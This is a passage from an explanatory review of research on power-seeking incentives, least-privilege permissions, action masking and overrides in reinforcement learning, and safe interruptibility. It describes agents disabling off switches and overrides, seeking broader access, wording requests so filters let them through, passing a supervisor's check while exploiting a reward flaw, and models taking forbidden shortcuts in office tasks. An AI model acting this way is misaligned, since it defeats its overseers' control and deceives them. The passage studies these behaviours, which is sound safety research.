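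Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the role of skill with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. The player can reach far more final screens by leaving the first room, so for most reward functions, a planner that picks the final screen with the highest reward will leave. DQN, an older learning algorithm, explores too poorly to get out, so rewards outside the room can't affect what it learns, and no change of reward can retarget it towards leaving. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training algorithms to be more retargetable, because people value algorithms that can train agents for many different tasks.

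In the dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner summarises the later theorems as showing that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the power available. This matches the increase from 2/3 to 9/10 in the small case. A single permission that gives an agent access to a whole company's systems should therefore worry an engineer more than one that gives it access to a second calendar.

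Turner and Tadepalli also list cases where their result should cause little concern. The agent's goals may match people's interests, or its decisions may not be retargetable. Its decisions may also be retargetable only over immediate actions, such as which key it presses first, and not over final outcomes.

### What access is worth and what it costs

In the small case, getting access has no drawbacks. An actual agent has to spend time on a request, may be refused, and may lose reward for asking. The following model uses made-up numbers to illustrate how these factors combine.

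Let $N$ be the value the agent can expect with its narrow permissions and $B$ the value with broader ones, both measured by its own goal. An attempt to get the broader access costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $q$. If the agent tries, it can expect $qB+(1-q)N-c$. If it doesn't, it can expect $N$. Trying is better when

$$q(B-N)>c$$

The table uses $B$ = 0.9 and $c$ = 0.1.

| Situation | N | q | Net gain from trying |
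|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tools fall well short of the task | 0.60 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Narrow tools nearly suffice | 0.82 | 1 | −0.02 |
| Narrow tools fall short, and one attempt in four succeeds | 0.60 | 0.25 | −0.025 |
| Narrow tools fall short, and the route is closed | 0.60 | 0 | −0.10 |

Removing permissions that the task does not need leaves $N$ unchanged and gives the agent no new reason to seek access. Cutting further lowers $N$, and in this example the incentive appears once $N$ falls below 0.8. A strict limit can therefore give an agent a reason to work around it when a slightly looser one would not. Closing the route to more access sets $q$ to zero, so the agent gains nothing by trying it, however badly it lacks the tools, but the task may then go undone. The agent may still try if its own estimate of $q$ is wrong. The engineer may also underestimate $q$, for example because of a forgotten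 password in a configuration file.

Seeking broader access is more worthwhile if the access lasts. With $N$ = 0.82, broader access adds 0.08 to each task, but the agent loses 0.1 by trying to get it. If the agent keeps the permission for a second task of the same kind, the total benefit is 0.16, which exceeds the loss. Permissions that expire at the end of a task prevent the benefit from building up in this way. The theorems with negligible discounting cover the opposite extreme, where the agent averages its reward over an endless future and a one-time loss has no effect on the average.

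Even a moderate cost makes access less attractive across possible goals. Suppose X, Y and Z each pay their reward once, and the rewards are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a cost $c$ for the access, the share of goals for which it is worthwhile is

$$\frac{2}{3}-c+\frac{c^{3}}{3}$$

At $c$ = 0.1 this is about 0.57, and at $c$ = 0.17 it is about one half. A designer could also add a penalty during training. Turner's dissertation introduces attainable utility preservation, which rewards an agent for completing its task but penalises it for changing its ability to achieve a range of other goals. The penalty would be large for acquiring a master password and very small for correcting a spelling mistake.

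An engineer usually estimates $N$ and $B$ for the task, but the agent's behaviour depends on their values for its learned goal. Suppose the calendar assistant has every permission it needs to book meetings, but it has learned to get as many people as possible to accept. $B$ and $N$ are equal for the task, but permission to accept invitations on other people's behalf would be very useful for the learned goal. Giving an agent enough access for its task therefore removes its incentive to gain more only to the extent that its learned goal matches the task.

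### Finding the incentive in a diagram

A designer can look for the same incentive without putting numbers on it. A causal influence diagram is a graph with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. One kind of node stands for the agent's decision, another for its reward, and the rest for everything else. For a calendar assistant that may ask for another department's calendars, the relevant part is

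request → access → meeting booked → reward

*Agent Incentives* (2021) uses these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. The definition keeps the agent's actual decision fixed but gives a variable the value it would have had under a different decision. If this would change the expected reward under every optimal policy, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on that variable. In a diagram with one decision, such an incentive is possible exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the reward. Access lies on such a path here, so the assistant can have a reason to influence it.

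Removing either of two arrows breaks the path. If the host grants access from a fixed list and ignores requests, no arrow runs from the request to the access, which corresponds to $q$ = 0. If the assistant can book the meeting equally well without the other calendars, no arrow runs from the access to the booking, which corresponds to $B$ = $N$. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) illustrates the second case with two diagrams. The agent has a control incentive on a sensitive variable only in the diagram where that variable influences the reward.

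Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) presented an earlier version of the method in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*. They wanted to find the points of influence that need extra protection, such as an agent's own reward mechanism. For one kind of incentive, they tested whether the agent would do better if it could set a variable at will. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) objects that this test counts events the agent cannot bring about. Under that test, a payroll system the agent had no way to open would still count as an incentive, because the agent would benefit from opening it. The later definition counts the payroll system only if the agent's decision can affect it.

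The diagram has to show true causes. *Agent Incentives* gives pairs of diagrams that are both acceptable under a weaker notion of causality, but only one in each pair yields the right incentives. An engineer who notices that tasks succeed whenever the access log has a new entry might draw an arrow from the log to the result. The agent would then appear to gain by writing to the log, when only the permission helps. Even a correct diagram does not show the size of an incentive, so the assistant with $N$ = 0.82 and the one with $N$ = 0.6 have the same path.

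### Useful to have and worth pursuing

The main philosophical objection also starts from the difference between the two versions of the diagram method. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* separates the claim that power would be useful to an agent from the claim that pursuing it would be rational. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many goals, but Gallow is not going to try to become one because of the time it would take and the likelihood of failure. Likewise, an agent that wants only to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources first. In the access model, the first claim depends only on $B-N$, while the second also depends on $q$ and $c$.

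Gallow then considers an agent with random desires and asks which choices become more likely. In a one-off decision between two acts with fixed consequences, neither act is more likely, since the desires are just as likely to rank one first as the other. The small case that gave the figure of 2/3 is different because the access route leads to a second choice, and Gallow also finds a bias in cases of that kind. Suppose a game offers a different prize each day, and the agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait. With ten prizes, the first is the best for only one random goal in ten, so an agent that can plan ahead waits on the first day nine times out of ten.

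A bias towards further choices can conflict with a bias towards safety or power. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time it survives, it faces the same choice again. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option. By the same logic, an agent might give up a secure permission for a gamble that could lead to many further decisions.

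Gallow also finds that, among three or more acts, an agent with random desires is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. Broad access to an unfamiliar system may leave more to chance than a narrow tool with a known effect, and if it does, this bias works against seeking broad access. The third bias is towards preserving one's own desires, which Gallow considers the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes even this, arguing that dropping a goal does not mean failing to take the means to any goal the agent still has. If so, an agent has less reason to seek control over its own training to protect its present goals.

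In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) answers Gallow with a more general definition of power. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one position offers everything another offers and more, an agent with random goals is strictly more likely to choose it. If the position extends the agent's reach in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1 and will accept a small risk to get there.

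Tarsney concedes that real choices rarely only add options, because most close off some possibilities while opening others. Gaining permissions comes closer than most choices, since an agent that gains access to a second folder usually keeps its access to the first. The trade-off is mostly the time the agent spends getting access and the risk of being refused.

Some kinds of power cannot be ranked without knowing the agent's goal. A case adapted from Tarsney's proof has three outcomes and two possible permissions. The first permission lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. An agent that likes two of the outcomes and dislikes the third can get an outcome it likes with probability 1 under the first permission and 4/5 under the second. For an agent that likes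 only one outcome, the probabilities are 1/2 and 3/5. An engineer ranking permissions by how tempting they are would therefore need to know which kind of agent would receive them.

Tarsney concludes that the argument is most predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Such power will tempt most agents unless their prospects without it are already very good (a high $N$ in the access model) or the downsides of seeking it are very large (a high $c$). In a world where even the strongest agents can't hope for that much power, the argument may predict little. Gaining power also doesn't always take it from someone else. An agent can read a colleague's calendar without reducing the colleague's own access, though moving credits out of another team's budget leaves that team with fewer.

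*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that any case for instrumental convergence needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that two existing accounts, one based on probability and one on fit, do not support the dangerous versions of the thesis. The access model assumes its own account by measuring everything in expected value. That is reasonable for an agent trained to maximise a score, but less obviously so for one whose goals cannot be measured on a single scale.

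### From random goals to trained agents

The power-seeking theorems show that rearranging a good reward function would produce many bad ones, but developers choose reward functions with some care, not at random. Thorstad (2024) calls this gap designer neutrality in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. Thorstad also argues that simple technical fixes may remove some of the modelled threats. Closing an access route is one such fix, provided the engineer knows about the route.

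Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that the agent learns some goal under which its behaviour in training was optimal. Training gives no information about the rewards of states the agent never visited, so swapping those rewards leaves the goal consistent with training. They then consider what happens when the agent reaches an unfamiliar state where it can either shut down or continue to other unfamiliar states.

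If an agent's goal favours shutting down, the discount factor is high and no rewards are negative, then shutdown must have a higher reward than any state the agent could keep returning to. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those states gives another goal that fits the training equally well but favours staying on. If $n$ such states are within reach, each goal that favours shutdown has $n$ counterparts that favour staying on, so at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals avoid shutdown, the same fraction as in the small case.

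The proof assumes that the agent picks uniformly at random among the goals that fit its training, and Krakovna and Kramar suggest that future work relax this assumption. Training could favour some of those goals heavily over others. The proof also assumes that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training. This assumption fails for a calendar assistant that gains a mailbox, since it can still return to the calendar. Goals for the mailbox may also resemble goals for the calendar, whereas the proof treats the new rewards as free to vary. The result shows that good behaviour in training is compatible with many goals that favour avoiding shutdown, but not that a given trained model has one.

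In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that agents have several goals and may refuse to sacrifice some of them for power. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even if sure to get away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. To support fears of catastrophe, proponents of the argument must show that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a related point about states, which may seek power without destroying all their competitors. Both objections concern how far an agent would go to gain power. An agent that borrows a colleague's password to finish a report causes no catastrophe, but it still breaks the limit that least privilege was supposed to set.

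Thorstad also expects language models' moral understanding to restrain them. Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise an outrageous method, but it is weak evidence about ordinary tool use, where the shortcut is small and the model has to act instead of answering a question. In simulated office tasks, models have taken shortcuts that their instructions forbade.

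Researchers also disagree about whether training weakens or strengthens the incentive. Thorstad argues that training on a broad range of situations makes badly mistaken goals less likely. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking, because an agent with such goals would behave well as long as it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. On that view, a high penalty $c$ during training could produce good behaviour that ends when the penalty disappears.

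## What agents learn when their actions are blocked during training

Blocking an action affects what an agent learns only through the data that reaches the training algorithm. Two hosts that block the same deletion can therefore produce different agents if only one records the attempt. Whether the agent learns to work around the block also depends on what the algorithm maximises.

### Four ways to stop a deletion

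Suppose a developer wants to stop a calendar assistant from deleting other people's appointments during training.

| Method | What happens | What the training record contains | What training can teach about the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | The assistant has no tool for deleting | Nothing about deletion | Nothing |
| Masked | The software sets the probability of deletion to zero wherever it is forbidden | Deletions only where they are allowed | Nothing about the forbidden cases |
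| Overridden | The assistant chooses to delete, and the host does something else | The chosen action, the executed action or both, and the result of the executed one | Depends on which action the record names |
| Penalised | The deletion goes through but lowers the reward | The deletion, its effects and the penalty | That deleting scores badly where the assistant tried it |

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues distinguish two kinds of override. Action replacement substitutes another safe action, such as a random one or one from a backup controller. Action projection substitutes the closest safe action, so a payment of 900 might become 500 if that is the limit. They compared both with masking on two control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small simulated aircraft. Replacement performed best on average over five learning algorithms.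 Performance improved further when the agent also lost reward each time the safety check intervened. However, these agents could not switch off the check, and a penalty can have a different effect on an agent that can.

### Lifting a mask

A policy usually gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, work through a case with four actions and equal scores, so each has a probability of 0.25. To mask the third action, the software replaces its score with a huge negative number, which leaves the others with a probability of 1/3 each. If the agent then takes the first action and earns a reward of 1, training moves the four scores in the direction

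$$(0.67,\ -0.33,\ 0,\ -0.33)$$

The zero means that this update gives the masked action's score no push in either direction. Training has neither encouraged nor discouraged the action.

Huang and Ontañón trained agents to harvest resources in a simple strategy game. At each step, the agent had to pick a unit to command, but most squares on the map held no unit it could use. With a mask blocking invalid choices, the agent earned the target score of 40 on every map size. The researchers then removed the mask to see how the trained agents would behave without it.

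| Map | Score with mask | Score after removal | Choices of an invalid unit per game after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 150 |

A game lasted at most 200 steps, so on the larger maps the agents spent most of their time on choices that the mask had previously ruled out. They had learned to choose among valid options but not to tell which options were valid. An invalid choice in this game only wastes a step, but a deletion that becomes possible when a company lifts a restriction has real effects.

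Penalties gave the agents information about invalid choices but made the task much harder to learn. On the smallest map, agents that lost 0.01 for each invalid choice scored 40, but a penalty of 1 kept the score at zero because it discouraged exploration. On the three larger maps, no penalty setting produced an average score above 1. A random choice of unit on the largest map is valid only 2 times in 576, so these agents rarely found anything that earned a reward.

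Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, identify another problem with training without a mask. Suppose an agent must walk down a corridor and then descend a staircase. In the corridor, "descend" does nothing useful, so training lowers its probability there. The network uses many of the same parameters for the corridor and the staircase, so "descend" also becomes less likely at the staircase, before the agent has ever reached it. If there are $n$ actions and the total suppression after $T$ updates is $K_T$, the probability of the action at the staircase is at most

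$$\frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}$$

With ten actions and $K_T$ = 3, this is about 0.5%, compared with 10% at the start.

By the same mechanism, an assistant that has often failed to delete other people's appointments might become reluctant to delete the user's own when asked. A developer might want some of this generalization, since it could also discourage the assistant from deleting appointments in calendars it has never seen. But the proof assumes that all actions start out equally likely, which isn't true of a language model already trained on text.

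While the mask is on, Zabounidis and colleagues also train the network to predict which actions are valid, and after training they use its predictions in place of the mask. The agent scored 43.2 this way and 43.9 with the true mask. It learns where the limits are but doesn't learn to respect them, because the software still applies the predicted limits to its choices.

### Chosen actions and executed actions

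An override separates what the agent chooses from what happens. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, describe this with a modified-action Markov decision process. It has the usual states, actions, transitions, rewards and discount factor, plus a function

$$P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$$

which gives the probability that action $a$ is carried out in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. Without overrides, this is just the probability that the policy picks $a$. They call $\pi$ the virtual policy and the resulting pattern of executed actions the empirical policy.

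The function can depend on the agent's whole policy, not only on its current action. For example, a supervisor might run the agent in a simulation first, or inspect the activity inside its network, and stop it if something looks wrong. The model also covers a robot that sometimes moves the wrong way because of a damaged motor. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) calls this line of work the closest formal match to the problem of a drone whose controls someone else temporarily takes over.

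An agent could avoid overrides, and so earn more reward, in two ways. A training method has an adversarial state incentive if it favours policies that steer towards situations with fewer overrides, for example by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch. This is closely related to the control incentives in influence diagrams. A method has an adversarial policy incentive if it favours policies that avoid triggering the override at the current step. For example, an agent might word a request so that a filter lets it through, or its network might come to look harmless to an inspector. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a trained action filter.

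### An override on publishing

Suppose a web agent can finish a draft in one step and then publish it for a reward of 1. With probability $p$, the host replaces "publish" with "stop", which ends the attempt with a reward of 0. The agent can also disable the override first, which takes one extra step. The discount factor is 0.9.

An agent trained to maximise the reward it actually receives compares two values:

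$$\text{leave the override on: } 0.9(1-p)\qquad\text{disable it: } 0.9^2=0.81$$

Disabling is better when $p$ > 0.1. If the host stops half of all attempts to publish, the first route is worth only 0.45.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, reaches a different answer. It keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each state. When the host overrides the agent, the agent is recorded as having stopped and received 0, so the value of "stop" is 0. The entry for "publish" is updated only when publishing goes ahead, so its value is 1. Q-learning values the step before by discounting the highest value available next. It therefore values leaving the override on at 0.9 and turning it off at 0.81, so it leaves the override on, even if $p$ is 0.5 or 0.9.

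This result depends on how the log records blocked actions. Suppose the host blocks exactly the same actions, but the log records "publish" whenever the agent chose to publish, even if the host stopped it. The value of "publish" then averages $1-p$. Q-learning compares $0.9(1-p)$ with 0.81, as the reward maximiser does, and learns to disable the override when $p$ > 0.1.

Adding a penalty for each override can make matters worse. If the agent loses $k$ whenever the host stops it, a reward maximiser prefers to disable the override when

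$$p>\frac{0.1}{1+k}$$

A penalty of 1 halves the threshold to 0.05. The penalty was supposed to discourage publishing, but it also means the agent loses more reward by leaving the override on. A penalty for disabling the override would have the opposite effect. With $p$ = 0.5, that penalty would have to be at least 0.36 to remove the advantage of disabling the override, and the training system would have to detect every time the agent did so.

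### Why the algorithms disagree

Without overrides, several ways of defining the best policy give the same answer. Langlois and Everitt prove that overrides pull them apart. Three of the definitions use an equation of the form

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s')$ is the value of the state that follows. They differ in how they calculate $V(s')$. Reward maximisation doesn't use the equation and scores each policy by the total reward it receives.

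| Objective | How it values the next state | Algorithm tested | Adversarial state incentive | Adversarial policy incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Total reward actually received | Evolution strategies | yes | yes |
| Bellman optimality | Best available action | Q-learning | no | no |
| Virtual policy value | Action the policy would choose | Virtual Sarsa | no | no |
| Empirical policy value | Action that is executed | Empirical Sarsa | yes | no |

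The override function does not appear in the Bellman optimality equation, so any solution is the best policy for a world without overrides. The virtual policy value leads to the same policy because it assumes that the agent's next choice will go through. The empirical policy value accounts for the next override. In the publishing example, it gives the finished draft a value of $1-p$, so disabling the override is the better choice when $p$ > 0.1. But it treats the current action as certain to go through, so the agent has no incentive to disguise that action. In some environments its equations have no solution, and the proof that Empirical Sarsa settles on a policy does not apply.

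Virtual Sarsa ignores overrides even though it is an on-policy algorithm, meaning that it learns the value of the behaviour it follows. This is a counterexample to researchers' earlier suspicion that the important difference was between on-policy algorithms and off-policy ones such as Q-learning, which can learn about a different policy.

### The experiments

In Langlois and Everitt's main experiment, an agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, and in 10% of cases it gets the opposite of what it chose. The agent can exploit a flaw in the reward. In the simulation, completing the task properly earns 0 and exploiting the flaw earns 1. In reality, the rewards are 2 and 3, respectively. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives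 −3.

Each algorithm had 100 training runs of ten million steps and produced the same policy in every run. The rewards below follow from the rules of the task.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.6 |
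| Evolution strategies | reality | completes | exploits | 2.7 |

Choosing reality and completing the task properly everywhere would earn 1.8 on average, but none of the algorithms settled on this. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa kept trying to exploit the flaw and getting caught. Empirical Sarsa moved to the simulation, where nobody intervenes. Evolution strategies, which try many variations of a policy and keep those that score well, produced a policy that behaves properly in the test and exploits the flaw in reality. Evolution strategies took far more training data than the other algorithms.

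Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest scores may be the most desirable, because their failures show the supervisor that the reward is flawed. The policy with the highest score hides the flaw. The agent doesn't need to understand that it is being supervised, since selection by total reward is enough to favour a policy that passes the check. The experiment has only three states in which the agent acts, so it shows that the mechanism is possible but not how often it would arise in a larger system.

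The other two main tests used small grids. In one, an off switch might permanently stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first pressed a button to disable the switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky gave a small reward but made 90% of the agent's later moves random, with a bias away from the goal. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. Some runs of Virtual Sarsa fluctuated on the off-switch task, probably because the learning rate was fixed.

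An algorithm that ignores supervisors' overrides also ignores damage to its own control over its actions. A designer can get the desired behaviour in both tests by choosing what to record in each. If the record contains the move that the agent chose before the whisky changed it, Q-learning treats the random movement as part of the environment and learns to avoid the bottle. Recording the off-switch test in the same way would teach the agent to disable the switch. This method also can't be used when the override depends on more than the agent's choice in the current state, as with the supervisor who runs a simulation.

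Another experiment included REINFORCE, which raises the probability of actions in high-scoring attempts. The agent chose among three options with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, but the environment tended to execute whichever options the policy made least likely. Evolution strategies gave the worst option a probability of 0.65, so the environment usually executed the best one, for an average reward of 0.55. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the best option and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the best and middle options and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt left to future work the question of why REINFORCE behaved differently from every other algorithm tested. This gap is important because language-model training often uses relatives of REINFORCE.

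### Interruptions and the need to explore

An override by a human operator is often called an interruption. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry in boxes from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, an operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The designers want the robot to prioritize the boxes outside, but the shutdowns give it a reason to stay indoors.

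*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the problem to several agents learning together. It points out that the technical challenge is training an agent so that it does not learn to avoid its kill switch, rather than installing the switch.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy. If $I(s)$ is the chance that state $s$ calls for an interruption and $\theta$ is the chance that the interruption then takes effect, the agent follows

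$$\theta I(s)\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}+\big(1-\theta I(s)\big)\,\pi$$

where $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$ is the behaviour imposed on it, such as stopping. A policy is safely interruptible if, after enough learning, it acts as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. It then has no learned tendency either to prevent interruptions or to seek them.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proves that Q-learning can still learn the policy that would be best without interruptions, while ordinary Sarsa may not. In the paper's counterexample, the discount factor is 0.5 and the agent can stay in a safe state for 0.9 per step. It can also earn 1 per step by moving to another state, where an operator may interrupt it. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 in total and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, the value of moving falls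 to 1.75 or less, and Sarsa learns to stay in the safe state. Safe Sarsa, a slightly modified version, fixes this by updating its estimates with the action that its own policy would have chosen next, even when an interruption imposed a different one.

All these guarantees require exploration. The proof for Q-learning assumes that the agent carries out every action in every state infinitely often. Langlois and Everitt note that the usual remedy, having the agent occasionally choose a random action, doesn't guarantee this, because the host can override the random choices too.

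In the publishing example, Q-learning goes wrong when $p$ = 1 because what it learns depends on the table's starting values, which a programmer may have picked without much thought. The host never lets the agent publish with the override on, so that action never appears in the record and its value never changes. If the table began with zeros, finishing the draft appears to be worth 0 while disabling the override is worth 0.81, so Q-learning learns to disable it. If the table began with ones, Q-learning leaves the override on.

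For this reason, Orseau and Armstrong keep $\theta$, the probability that an interruption takes effect, below 1 during learning and let it approach 1 over time. One schedule that meets the conditions of their proof is $\theta_t=1-c'/\log t$. With $c'$ = 1, about 7% of interruptions would still fail after a million steps. A smaller constant reduces the failures but also makes the blocked actions rarer in the data. Occasional failures may be acceptable in a simulation, but a company could hardly let an agent occasionally delete real records to meet the proof's conditions.

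*Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) describes another way to keep the data complete. Suppose a robot must never turn right twice in a row. It can't turn right at a square it reached by turning right, but it can if it reached that square another way. The data can therefore include every action at every square without the robot breaking the rule. Some rules don't allow this. If the robot may turn right only after moving up twice, it can never turn right in the bottom two rows. The paper gives a test for whether a rule preserves the best policy, but the test works only if the environment is fully known and has no randomness. The method also can't help with an action that is forbidden no matter how the agent arrived.

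Orseau and Armstrong assume that the task's reward is correct and ask only whether interruptions distort what the agent learns. A safely interruptible agent with a bad reward would still learn bad behaviour. They also exclude planned interruptions, such as a shutdown every night at two, where the agent should prepare by saving its work. An agent that assumed the shutdown would never happen would have no reason to save anything.

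### Language-model agents trained on outcome reward

In *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to move around a simulated room. The model read a description of what it could see and chose a command such as "turn left". Software outside the model then carried out the command and returned a new description and a reward. They trained the model with PPO, an algorithm in the same family as REINFORCE.

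A tool-using agent has the same loop. If it writes a call that the permissions forbid, a host such as Progent returns an error. The record keeps the forbidden call as the model's choice and the error as the environment's response. In Langlois and Everitt's terms, the block is part of the state transition, not a modified action. Even Q-learning would take into account a block recorded this way.

REINFORCE credits actions with the reward that the attempt received, so in the publishing example it favours disabling the override when $p$ > 0.1, as reward maximisation does. Changing the record from "publish" to "stop" would not prevent this, because the earlier decision to leave the override on would still get credit only for the reward that followed. If training doesn't discount later rewards, the expected reward is $1-p$ with the override on and 1 with it disabled, so any chance of an override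 makes disabling it worthwhile unless the extra step reduces the reward in some other way.

Training a language-model agent on outcome reward while refusing some of its calls is therefore most like reward maximisation, the case with both adversarial incentives. This is an inference from how the algorithms work. Orseau and Armstrong explicitly left open whether methods that search directly for a policy can be made safely interruptible, and Carta and colleagues did not test overrides.

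The inference also depends on the agent disabling the override in some training attempts. If a route exists but the agent almost never tries it, the habit may not appear before training ends. A program that starts with random moves might take a very long time to find such a route. A language model might find it sooner, because its pretraining text may include instructions for editing a configuration file or turning off a check.

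Carta and colleagues found some evidence that earlier knowledge affects how agents handle useless actions. They trained agents to walk to an object with 3, 6 or 9 available commands, of which only the same 3 were useful. The extra commands slowed down the agents without a pretrained language model but had no effect on the agent with one. They suggest that the language model quickly discarded the useless commands. The model was small by current standards and each setting had two training runs, but the result indicates why the table of four methods needs adjusting for language models. Training without a tool gives no data about that tool, but the model may already have tendencies towards it from pretraining. The model can also write a call to a tool that isn't on its list, in which case the action is refused rather than absent.

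Training on one set of commands also carried over poorly to another. When Carta and colleagues replaced the commands with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", the trained model's success rate fell by 87%, to 12%, compared with 1% for the untrained model. A developer who adds a tool after training therefore can't assume that the agent's habits with the old tools will transfer to it, even if it does much the same thing.

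A developer could try to remove the incentive by discarding every overridden attempt. This would work in the publishing example, where the remaining attempts would give 0.9 for leaving the override on and 0.81 for disabling it. But Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted attempts is likely to introduce its own bias. If the host mainly stops bad drafts, the remaining attempts make publishing look safer than it is, and the agent loses examples it could have used to learn to write better drafts.

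*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) questions part of the theory behind these predictions. It shows that one influence diagram can support different conclusions about incentives, depending on facts the diagram leaves out, and names Langlois and Everitt's paper among those that rely on such diagrams. It also redraws that paper's diagram, because the original could suggest that the agent sees the override before it chooses. The objection applies only to conclusions drawn from diagrams alone, since the equations, convergence proofs and experiments do not depend on how the diagram is drawn.

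Retraining an agent under a different rule for overriding its actions would usually produce a different policy, but changing the rule after training generally would not change the policy by itself. A language-model agent's parameters also stay fixed while it works, but it reads error messages and can respond to a refusal by choosing another tool, asking for permission or looking for a way around the block. Training on many attempts with refused tool calls would favour whichever of these responses most often led to the reward.

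## Why narrow training leaves an agent's goals uncertain

Removing an action from training keeps the agent from practising it, but the developer also can't see how the agent would use it. An agent with few options may behave the same way under many different goals. Its behaviour will reveal which goal it has only when it gets an option that is more useful for some of those goals than for others.

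### A support agent with one tool

Suppose a company trains an agent to handle support tickets. The agent can only send fixes from an approved list, and a ticket closes when the customer confirms that the fix worked. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each closed ticket. It might learn to solve customers' problems or to close tickets.

If fix $i$ works with probability $p_i$ and customers answer honestly, sending it solves the problem with probability $p_i$ and closes the ticket with the same probability. Both goals therefore favour the same fix on every ticket. Bayes' rule gives the effect on an observer's opinion:

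$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{solve problems})}{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{close tickets})}$$

The fraction is 1 for every ticket, so 10,000 well-handled tickets leave the odds exactly where they started.

The company then adds a tool that closes any ticket directly. Suppose an agent that aims to solve problems would close an unsolved ticket 2% of the time, by mistake, and an agent that aims to close tickets would do so 90% of the time. If the agent closes one unsolved ticket, the odds that it aims to close tickets rise by a factor of 45. If it leaves one open, the odds that it aims to solve problems rise by a factor of 9.8. Either observation provides more evidence about the agent's goal than the previous 10,000 did.

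The goals can also lead to different behavior without a new tool. If the agent can write its own messages, it can talk customers into confirming fixes that didn't work. The table includes another goal that fits the original training, which is to score well with whatever grades the tickets.

| Goal | Approved fixes only | Free-text messages | Tool that closes tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve problems | Send the best fix | Explain the fix and ask if it worked | Close only solved tickets |
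| Close tickets | Send the best fix | Press the customer to confirm | Close everything at once |
| Score well with the grader | Send the best fix | Depends on what the grader seems to check | Depends on what the grader seems to check |

### The set of goals that training leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, studied a closely related problem, in which an algorithm watches an expert and tries to work out the expert's reward function. Let $f(R)$ be the data that an observer would see if the true reward were $R$. Two reward functions are indistinguishable when

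$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)$$

Every reward function belongs to a group whose members all produce the same data. If the group has more than one member, the reward is only partially identifiable, and more data of the same kind can't narrow it down further. For the support agent, the "expert" is the trained agent and the observer is the developer.

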